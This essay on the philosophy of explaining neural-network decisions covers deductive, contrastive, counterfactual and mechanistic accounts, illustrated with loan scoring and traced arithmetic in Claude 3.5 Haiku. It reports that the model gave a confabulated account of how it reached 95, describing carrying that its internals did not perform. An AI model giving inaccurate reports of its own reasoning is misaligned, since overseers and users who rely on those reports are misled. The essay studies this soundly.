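# What counts as an explanation of a deep neural network's decisions, and whether it must be put into words

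## What there is to explain in a deep network, and what "articulable" means

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but an automatic training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the program does with an input. When a network scores a loan application or analyzes a medical scan, there is no written rule to consult, and people disagree about what would count as explaining the output. Philosophers of science have argued about explanation in general since the 1940s, and philosophers, linguists and sociologists have long studied people who can do things that they cannot put into words. Both bodies of work bear on the open question of whether an explanation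 of a network's decision has to be articulated, meaning stated in words, formulas or explicit rules.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

A simple addition illustrates most of the issues. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A language model is a network that predicts what comes next in a text. Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with 95 without writing out any working, so the whole calculation happens inside the network.

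Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One is rough. Components that respond to "add something near 57" drive components for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which drive components for "the sum is near 92". The other path is exact but covers only the last digit. Components that respond to a number ending in 9 drive components for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which drive components for "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, points out that one might instead have guessed that the model had memorised an enormous table of sums or that it used the column method children learn at school. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is an entry in the one-digit addition table, which many people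 also know by heart, but the rough estimate replaces the carrying used in the school method.

The researchers then asked the model, in ordinary words, how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They traced the 95 in this longer conversation too and found the same set of components at work, so the model had not switched to the school method for the occasion. Its self-report, the account it gave of how it reached its own answer, was a confabulation: it sounded sincere and did not describe what had produced the answer. (How often this happens, in models and in people, is a matter for later.)

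### Weights, activations and training

Most of the numbers set during training are weights. A layer in its simplest form takes a list of numbers *x* and computes max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and the "max" replaces every negative result with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and becomes the next layer's input. Language models also have attention layers, which move information from one word's position in the text to another's. The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations vary.

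Training starts from weights that produce nonsense. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next word of some existing text. Nobody programmed Claude 3.5 Haiku to estimate the total and work out the last digit separately when adding numbers. Anthropic writes that such strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

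To find the two paths, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network that imitates the original with 30 million features. They did this because a single unit in a layer, a neuron, tends to respond to many unrelated things. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a word, an object or a property like "ends in 5". They traced which features drove which others on a given prompt, then tested their findings by intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state to see how the output changes. In one test, the model predicted the year of publication in an academic citation. The journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959. The model predicted 1995, using the same "6 plus 9" feature as in the plain sum. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

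That is good evidence that the feature does what its label describes. The account as a whole is less secure, because the substitute network copies the original imperfectly, the researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand, and they report that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of component in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from a different company, across 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. Some neurons track the last digit of the sum, others the tens digit, and at least one whether the sum is odd or even. This analysis used the model's own neurons instead of a substitute network, so the separate handling of the last digit is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's tool.

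*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a test of how a model carries digits in addition. The experimenters copied the internal state responsible for the tens digit in 347 + 482 = 829 into the model while it worked on 347 + 231 = 578. The output should be 528 if each digit position has its own circuit, and 628 if a carry travels along with the tens digit. The paper concludes that sums with a carry rely on the same digit-by-digit circuits as sums without one. This division of labour differs somewhat from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which involves a rough estimate, and the details may well vary between models.

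### Why a list of the weights is not enough

Anthropic's engineers could print out every weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a patient person could use the printout to calculate the model's answer, 95, by hand. That person would reproduce the output without learning that the model treats the last digit separately, or what it would do if that path failed. Anthropic reports that even with the tracing tools, people need a few hours to understand what happens on a prompt of a few dozen words.

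Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives a reason for this. He starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. Opacity is therefore relative to the person trying to understand the system, and which elements are relevant depends on who that is. Deep networks often represent abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights, so someone who knows all the weights and none of those properties still lacks the elements that matter. Zednik observes that developers, who normally have the weights, are often the first to ask for more explanation.

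Quantity is also an obstacle to explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?*, a much-cited 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, says that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to a prediction, users cannot be expected to comprehend it, "even if individual weights can be inspected" (quoted in *Making AI Intelligible*, a 2024 book on the philosophy of AI). One might reply that this is a fact about human patience and memory, and that the weights do contain the explanation for a reader with more of both. One point on which the views in the later sections differ is whether an explanation can exist that no human could take in.

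### Four things to explain

"Explain the network" can mean different things. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, divides machine learning into a system in the world, the data sampled from it, the function from inputs to outputs that the network has learned, the model that computes this function, and the procedure that trained the model. Any of these can be explained or used in an explanation.

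Most often the request concerns a single decision. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, work through an invented loan case. A model scores each applicant's risk of default between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. One applicant has a low income, a steady job and two recent defaults. A technique called SHAP splits the score into a starting value plus a contribution from each input:

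0.4 (starting value) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (job) = 0.8

The score is over the threshold, and the defaults raised it the most. Räz points out that the applicant may want a narrower explanation, such as why the application was refused rather than approved, or which small change to it would have reversed the decision.

Explaining a general ability is different from explaining a single decision. Averaging the size of each contribution over many applicants shows what the loan model relies on overall, which a single refusal cannot show. Similarly, the trace for 36+59 explains only one answer. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to explaining the model's ability to add when they found the "6 plus 9" feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and columns of business costs as well as in citations, but they could not say how the model recognises that these texts call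 for addition.

One can also ask how training produced the ability. Lindsey and colleagues explain the false self-report this way. They suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add separately, because adding correctly helped it predict the next word. Nothing forced its explanations to match its method of adding. This account is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because the tracing examined the finished model, not its training.

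Finally, someone may want to understand the part of the world that the network models. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, uses the example of weather forecasting. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained a set of 32 networks that forecast the global weather only slightly less well than a leading European forecasting centre's model, with almost no meteorology built in. A scientist could find out exactly how such a network arrived at its forecast of a storm and still not know why storms form. Beisbart argues that the network would have to contain an explanation of the weather to help scientists understand this, and scientists typically do not know whether it does.

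Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, warn that philosophical writing on networks often conflates these last two projects. They are easy to confuse because "model" can mean either the network itself, as a model of the weather, for example, or a simplified model of the network. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many explanation methods make a network's computation more visible but leave largely unresolved what the network has learned to represent.

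The explanation a person needs depends on their role. In Zednik's version of the loan case, the clerk who enters the data needs to know what goes in and what comes out. An applicant or a regulator needs to know which facts about the applicant affected the decision, and the engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how it computes the score. But Räz notes that even if an applicant asks only about the output, the best answer may have to draw on the model's inner workings and its training.

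### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Tajouri and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, for which a person in fact does it. An earlier version of the entry uses Othello to show that the two can differ. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief helps to explain the killing but does nothing to justify it, since she is innocent.

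The same is true of the loan case. If the applicant's foreign place of birth had contributed the most to the score, the sum would explain the refusal just as well, but the refusal would be indefensible.

In the addition case, by contrast, what the model wrote about carrying the 1 is a good justification of 95 but a false explanation of how the model reached it. Anyone who follows the steps can confirm that the answer is right. The steps may therefore help a reader decide whether to trust the answer, but they may mislead one who wants to predict what the model will do with the next sum. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision, is a standard for explanations, and a justification can be sound without meeting it.

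### Articulable by whom?

Calling something articulable means claiming that someone can put it into words. Asking whether an explanation must be articulable therefore raises at least three questions, which differ in who must be able to do so.

In the addition case, the model failed to state how it reached its decision, but it was asked only once, in a casual way, and another prompt might have drawn out a better reply. Even a correct reply would not be enough, because a later model could have learned about the two paths from its training text and could repeat them without access to its own workings. For a network to state how it decided, in the sense that matters here, its statement has to depend on the process it describes.

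In this case, an investigator can state at least the main steps of the network's method. Lindsey and colleagues described both paths in a few lines of plain English. The network's failure to describe its method was therefore not evidence that the method could not be described.

An investigator may be unable to state what a network is doing for either of two reasons. The investigator may lack only time or better instruments, in which case existing human concepts would be enough. Or the network may rely on patterns that match no concept anyone has yet formed, so that even with perfect instruments the investigator could not put them into words. Ordinary arithmetic concepts, such as "near 92" and "ends in 5", were enough to describe the traced part of the addition. But every trace by this method leaves a remainder of the original network's activity that the substitute network fails to reproduce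 and the researchers cannot interpret. The addition case does not show whether interpreting that remainder would take better tools or new concepts.

Proponents of the main views on explanation weigh these three questions differently. Some philosophers of science take an explanation to be a set of statements, so for them an explanation is articulated by definition. Others focus on the mechanism, meaning the internal parts and how they act together, and treat words as one of several ways to describe it. Linguists hold that speakers have rules of grammar they cannot state, and that it is the linguist's job to state them. Philosophers and sociologists who write about tacit knowledge, which guides what people do without being stated, disagree about whether an outsider could always put it into words. Others hold that well-chosen examples, or practice, can explain what no statement captures.

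## The view that an explanation is a set of statements

On one long-standing view in the philosophy of science, an explanation consists of statements, so nothing counts as one until someone has stated it. Much of the view's appeal comes from what people can do with statements. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she owes £20,000. She can check the figure against her records, or dispute its relevance, perhaps because most of the debt is a student loan that she repays only when she earns enough. She can generalise from it and expect the bank to refuse a colleague with the same income and debt. She can also pass it on to an adviser who has never seen the bank's software. People can't do these things with a loan officer's hunch or a network's pattern of activations until someone puts at least part of it into words or figures.

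Even a false statement has some of these merits. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement about carrying the 1 was definite enough for researchers to check it against the model's internal states and find it wrong.

### Laws, conditions and a printout of the weights

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the view its classic form. They divide an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes what happened (the sentence, they stress, and not the event). The explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. Some of these state particular conditions, C, and others state general laws, L. Together they must entail the explanandum, E:

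C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ and L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

The laws must be necessary for the deduction, the explanans must be testable by experiment or observation, and its sentences must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the tube widens before the mercury warms up, so the column falls first. Anyone who had these sentences in advance could have predicted the drop, and Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. Many everyday explanations are incomplete by this standard. For example, "The car turned over because a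 tyre blew out" leaves out the laws and most of the conditions that would have made the accident predictable.

An invented loan model fits the scheme easily. The bank computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years

with income and debt in tens of thousands of pounds and "years" as the time in the current job. It approves anyone who scores 5 or more. The applicant earns £40,000, owes £20,000 and has been in her job for two years, so she scores 8 − 6 + 2 = 4 and the bank refuses her. Her three figures are the conditions, the formula and the threshold do the work of laws, and the refusal follows.

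A deep network fits the scheme just as well. The general statement specifies the calculation the network carries out on any input, including the value of every weight. We can deduce the output 95 by arithmetic from this statement and the input "36+59=". The statement is true and testable, and the deduction needs it.

A critic might object that a statement about one company's program is not a law. Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a generalisation a law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", which is a law, with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which is true only by accident. The statement about the network resembles the one about gases in an important way, because we can infer from it what the output would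 have been for inputs that nobody has tried, whereas we can't infer from the baldness of the present board whether a new member would be bald. A critic who still objects could derive the output from the laws of physics and the state of the computer's chips, but that derivation would be longer and no more enlightening.

So a printout of the weights, together with the input, is fully articulated and meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but it fails to explain the output because it does not reveal the model's two paths. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) calls such a system a "mathematical glass box", in which every operation can be inspected but the formal account does not show what the parts contribute to the output.

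Philosophers found the same weakness in the scheme long before deep learning. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same laws, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall. The loan formula can be reversed in the same way. A score of 4, a debt of 2 and two years in the job entail an income of 4, but the bank's score does not explain the applicant's income.

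Wesley Salmon said that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In his example, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. A printout of a network contains many such irrelevancies, because when a unit outputs zero for a given input, the weights leading out of it do not affect the result.

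Most critics concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, and some concluded that it doesn't need laws. Michael Scriven argued against the need for laws with the example of an inkwell that tips over because someone's knee hit the desk. Hempel answered that anyone who says the knock "caused" the spill tacitly claims that some law links such knocks to such spills. Whoever is right, "my knee hit the desk" is still a statement, so the example doesn't show that an explanation can go without words.

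### Why this rather than that?

If a complete derivation contains too much, there must be some way to choose which part of it to give. Van Fraassen (1980) argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and therefore not an argument or a list of propositions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, a why-question specifies a fact, a set of alternatives to contrast with it, and a kind of relevance, such as cause or purpose. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one is warped when the one beside it is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. In a power station, it may also be a question about the purpose of the shape.

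The refused applicant may have a neighbour with the same income and the same time in his job who owes only £10,000. He scores 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the answer to "why me and not him?" is her larger debt. She may also have a colleague with the same debt and the same two years in the job who earns £50,000. The colleague scores 10 − 6 + 2 = 6, so the answer to "why me and not her?" is the applicant's lower income. The answer depends on whom she is compared with, even though the bank's formula and her own figures are the same in both cases.

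Peter Lipton proposed that one explains why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) recommends this rule, called the Difference Condition, to computer scientists. In a standard example, Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Only Smith had untreated syphilis, which explains the difference even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to entail the outcome, but this one is no worse for not doing so.

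Lipton's rule is a philosopher's proposal, but there is also evidence about how people explain things. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, largely from philosophy and psychology, and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than all of them, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

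Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people read about a Mr Jones who died when a truck hit his car, then complete a sentence that began "if only". People tended to change whichever detail was unusual, which was his route home in one version of the story and his early departure from work in another. Other participants, who imagined themselves as relatives of the truck's teenage driver, more often changed something the driver had done. The causes of the crash were much the same throughout, but which one people chose depended on what was unusual and whose point of view they took.

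Miller adds that an explanation need not be in natural language. In a dialogue he invented, a program labels a picture as a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs. When asked how it knows, the program highlights the legs on the picture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a more radical view, held by some cognitive scientists, that an explanation is a mental representation, or even the activation of patterns in a neural network. On that view, a statement is at most a means of producing an explanation in someone's head. But other people cannot check a thought that stays in one person's head, and the main reason for wanting statements was that others could check them.

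Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen's contrastive approach placed no limits on relevance, so the position of the planets could "explain" the time of someone's death to a questioner who cared about astral influence. One can answer that current science rules out astral influence, but this answer is less help with deep networks, where scientists often disagree about whether something explains. Knoks and Raleigh report a related complaint by Juan Durán, that different audiences need different information but this has no bearing on what an explanation is. They think the complaint applies to Miller, and they have some grounds. Miller writes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces may sometimes be better than a likelier one, which may be good advice about persuasion but gives up faithfulness.

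### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the contrastive idea into a procedure that a computer can run. A counterfactual explanation gives the input values that led to the score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant any of the following:

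- If you had earned £45,000, we would have approved the loan (9 − 6 + 2 = 5).
- If you had owed £16,666, which is about 1.67 in the formula's units, we would have approved the loan (8 − 5 + 2 = 5).
- If you had been in your job for three years, we would have approved the loan (8 − 6 + 3 = 5).

These statements are contrastive in Miller's sense, as *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes, and the applicant can understand them without knowing the formula. Wachter and colleagues regard that as the main advantage. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, and large networks have millions of weights, so they doubt whether a comprehensible account of a network's internal logic is possible at all. (The later tracing of 36 + 59 suggests that it sometimes is, at least in part.)

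For a formula with three inputs one can find the counterfactuals by hand. For a network, a program searches for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real input, f is the model, y′ is the score she would need, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, the second penalises large changes to the input, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′. This search is much like training, except that it adjusts the example instead of the weights.

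The result depends heavily on the choice of distance d. If d is the sum of the squared changes in the loan model's three inputs, the search stops at a score of about 4.58 with λ = 0.1, 4.93 with λ = 1 and 4.99 with λ = 10. As λ grows, the solution approaches a combination of earning about £1,430 more, owing about £2,140 less and staying in the job for another 26 days. Squared distances favour small changes to every input, and such advice is hard to take in.

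Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest adding up the plain changes, each divided by how much that input typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people in the data from the median of input k. A search that uses this measure tends to change only a few inputs. If the deviation is £15,000 for income, £5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job, the income change has a distance of 0.33, the extra year 0.5 and the debt change 0.67, so the search returns the income change. If debts at this bank varied more, with a deviation of £15,000, the debt change would have a distance of only 0.22 and the search would return that instead. The result would differ because of the other applicants, even though this applicant and the formula were the same.

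Wachter and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in a real network. They trained one with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5. With plain squared distance, the search doubled the grade average to 4.8, barely changed the exam score and changed the student's race to white. With the weighted distance, it left the grade average alone, raised the exam score to 35.8 and again changed the race. For another student, the plain distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have.

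The counterfactual changed this student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it is only one of the ways to change the result.

Counterfactuals are harder to use as explanations for images. Researchers already used nearly the same search to fool image classifiers, by finding tiny, often invisible changes to a picture that make a network label it differently. Wachter and colleagues call this a counterfactual "by a different name". A statement such as "if these pixels had been very slightly darker, the network would have called the elephant a car" can be true and fit their definition, but a viewer learns almost nothing from it. They suggest that such altered pictures lie slightly outside the range of real images, and conclude that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations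 for images until researchers can characterise that range.

Counterfactuals about loans can also describe situations that are unlikely to arise, because the method treats the inputs as independent. If the applicant gets her £45,000 by changing employer, her years in the job fall to zero, her score becomes 9 − 6 + 0 = 3, and the bank refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because an accurate model of how people's circumstances affect one another is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They suggest offering several varied counterfactuals, including some that change more than one input.

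### Which answer is the explanation?

The bank can truthfully say both that a higher income would have reversed the refusal and that a lower debt would have. The formula doesn't make either of them *the* explanation. The contrast can decide between them, as when the applicant compares herself with her neighbour. If she asks only why the bank refused her rather than approving her, both answers remain, and the choice depends on what she wants to do. Wachter and colleagues list three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different one next time. An applicant with savings but a fixed salary will want to hear about the debt, while one who suspects that the bank recorded her income wrongly will want to hear about income.

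Which answer the bank should give depends on what the applicant wants to know, but the formula determines whether that answer is true, so explanation is not merely a matter of taste. "You would have got the loan if you lived in another district" is false, even if the applicant wants to hear it, because the formula does not use addresses. This also addresses part of Durán's complaint, since a bank can fit its answer to the audience without applying a weaker standard of truth.

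The complaint still holds in another respect, because counterfactuals about inputs describe what a model does but not how it does it. "If the second number had been 60, the answer would have been 96" is equally true of a child who carries digits and of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses two parallel paths.

### Knowledge with a rationale

A true counterfactual also doesn't show the applicant whether the bank's rule is a good one. In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies (2024) asks what kind of knowledge a network provides and contrasts two kinds. Knowledge-how, an idea he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is the ability to do something well, whether or not one can state rules for it. Knowledge with a rationale is knowledge that people can support by explaining it with a theory or a cause.

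His main example comes from Leibniz. People in the ancient world had observed countless times that day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to think that this happens everywhere, because it doesn't happen near the poles. More observations from the same places would not have revealed the mistake. Newton's theory, together with the rotation of the earth, explains the regularity and where it fails. It also allows seemingly unrelated evidence about tides and pendulums to support the corrected version.

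Gillies holds that deep networks provide knowledge-how, for instance in recognising speech, translating and playing Go, but that in general they do not provide knowledge with a rationale. To give a result a rationale, people have to connect it with theories and causes they already understand, and they cannot do this with a function spread over millions of weights. This matters most where others are entitled to challenge the decision. A judge, for example, has to defend a verdict in terms that an appeal court can examine. A network trained on past hiring decisions could pick candidates, but without a stated rationale people might not notice that it had also learned the prejudices of earlier selectors.

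He grants that methods for explaining networks have had some success and may have more. Following Emily Sullivan, he also grants that people can learn something from the training data even when the weights are unintelligible. Her example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers thought this might be because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests does little to separate patients who will develop it from those who will not. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the disease itself.

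The argument is sound for a network that outputs only a label or a score, but weaker for one that outputs text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 justifies its answer of 95 even though the model did not calculate it that way, so an opaque process can produce a clear rationale for its result.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom give a deeper argument for putting explanations into words than the convenience of statements. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that to credit someone with knowledge is to place them in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe a state inside them. Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A parrot can learn to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person, but it does not claim that anything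 is red, because it does not understand what follows from the claim, what would rule it out or what would count in its favour. For Brandom, a reason is something people can give when challenged and ask others for, and anyone who makes a claim commits to defending it.

On this view, a network that merely outputs "refuse" is like the parrot: it has no reasons for the refusal, even if the bank does, and however well researchers understand the network's internal workings. Something is a reason only if it can play a part in this exchange, so putting reasons into words does more than report reasons that already exist in some other form.

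The best objection is that someone can take part in the exchange competently and still give a false account of why they acted. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a good reason for an action, and perform the action, without having done it for that reason. He argued that the difference is whether the reason caused the action. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it carried the 1 is a reason of the kind that Sellars and Brandom describe, and the model could presumably defend it, but carrying the 1 did not produce the 95.

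A follower of Brandom can reply that further questions expose many false reasons. For example, a bank contradicts itself if it rejects an applicant because of debt and then approves someone with a larger debt and an otherwise identical file. But questions can do this only when the stated reason and the real process lead to different decisions. The school method and the model's two paths give the same answer whenever both work correctly, so asking for more sums would not show which one the model used. The researchers found the discrepancy by looking at the model's internal states.

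## The view that an explanation describes the mechanism inside the network

Mechanist philosophers of science hold that scientists explain something by finding the parts that produce it and working out how those parts act together. Researchers had to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to learn how it adds, as these philosophers would expect.

Wesley Salmon compared several conceptions of explanation in *Scientific Explanation* and argued for a causal one, on which to explain an event is to show how it fits into the web of causes. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) say more about this web by defining mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". This is one of the three definitions that philosophers cite most often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. When one nerve cell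 signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that cross a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing and binding are activities. If a scientist draws the process as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is.

This account does not need the laws that Hempel's account requires. Machamer and colleagues point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet biologists explain a great deal by describing that binding. In a neural network, the entities are neurons, features or larger components, and the activities include driving, suppressing and copying.

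A description can be true and predict well without being mechanistic. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a nerve cell's membrane conducts sodium and potassium during an impulse. The equations are surprisingly accurate, but Craver notes in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014) that they did not explain how the membrane changes its conductance. Biologists could explain that only after they discovered channels that open and close as the voltage changes. Similarly, the formula *a* + *b* predicts the answers of any network that adds well, but does not show how the network arrives at them.

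### Causes as what makes a difference

Parts of a network are often active together without one causing the other, so mechanists need a way to tell causation from correlation. The philosopher James Woodward proposes that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argues that a successful explanation identifies such dependencies.

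For a change to be made "in the right way", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* requires it to be "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the factor under test. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm. But if someone first checked the air pressure and set the needle to match, the needle would still predict storms without causing them. Similarly, giving patients a useless drug is not a surgical change if the act of treating them makes them feel better.

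Critics object that the test is circular, since intervening on something already means causing a change in it. Interventionists such as Woodward accept this. They aim to clarify causal claims by connecting them with experiments, not to define causation in non-causal terms. Critics also object that there are many causes people cannot manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides. Interventionists answer that an intervention need not be a human action. The problem hardly arises in a neural network, because a researcher can set any activation to any value.

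Inputs such as the loan applicant's debt also pass Woodward's test, so the test alone does not favour looking inside the network. But Craver argues that someone who knows a system's parts can better predict what will happen if one breaks or changes, and can better control the system.

### Does the mechanism itself explain?

Mechanists disagree about whether an explanation is the mechanism itself or a description of it. Craver defends the first answer, called the ontic view. He distinguishes several senses of "explain". People say that a lecturer explains the nerve impulse, and that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations or the lecturer's mental picture explain it. They also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it, which could be true even if nobody had ever thought about nerve cells. Salmon wrote of explanations in this last sense that "they exist whether or not anyone ever discovers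 or describes them".

Craver argues that people can sensibly talk about explanations that nobody has found, or that are too complex for anyone ever to understand. He also makes an argument about the standards for judging explanations. Suppose a lecturer persuades a class that tiny black holes inside cells produce nerve impulses. The students feel that they understand, but they are wrong because nerve cells don't work that way. Craver concludes that theories of explanation should begin with the mechanism and only then take up the interesting question of how to simplify it for an audience.

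On the ontic view, the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku explained the answer 95 before anyone traced them. On this view, an explanation can exist even if no one has put it into words or ever could.

Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, defend the epistemic view, on which explanations are representations that aim at knowledge. They agree that "explain" has several senses but deny that this shows that mechanisms explain anything. They argue that a cause explains nothing until someone cites it, just as a key opens nothing until someone uses it, even though people say that a key opens a door. They also object that the causes in the world are particular events, such as these ions crossing this membrane now, whereas scientists mostly want to explain kinds of event, such as nerve impulses in general. Because kinds have no causal effects, Wright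 and van Eck doubt that a purely physical "explanation" could explain them.

Sheredos, in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, replies that their arguments assume what they set out to prove. He has a point about the comparison with a key, which will persuade only someone who already thinks of explaining as something people do. But Craver's argument from language is no stronger, because "This has an undiscovered explanation" may mean only that there is a mechanism someone could describe. His argument from standards is better. It shows that a good explanation has to match the mechanism, but Wright and van Eck can accept that, because a representation can be accurate or inaccurate. Illari (2013) argues that good mechanistic explanations have to meet both kinds of standard, by describing real mechanisms in a way that gives people understanding, and thinks that Craver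 and his main opponent, William Bechtel, agree about this.

On the epistemic view, an explanation need not be in words. Wright and van Eck count diagrams, equations and mental models among the representations that can explain, so a researcher who grasps a diagram of the two paths has an explanation even if she can't put it into sentences. The two views differ on networks whose internal patterns match no concept that anyone has. On Craver's view, the decisions of such a network have explanations that nobody can yet state, while on Wright and van Eck's view they have causes but no explanations yet. In practice the difference is small, because on both views researchers understand the network only once they can represent its mechanism correctly.

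### Swapping one internal state for another

Interpretability researchers use a version of Woodward's test to find out whether a representation is correct. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with a network that takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds *c*.

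In an interchange intervention, the researcher first runs the network on (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. She then runs it on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations of the chosen neurons, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. Finally, she runs it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrites those neurons with the copied activations. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

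An output of 12 would show that the neurons matter, but it would not yet single out the hypothesis. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so carrying over any two of them gives 12. A swap from (4, 7, 4) separates the possibilities:

| What the neurons store | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
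| *b* + *c* | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 15 |
| nothing the sum depends on | 6 | 6 |

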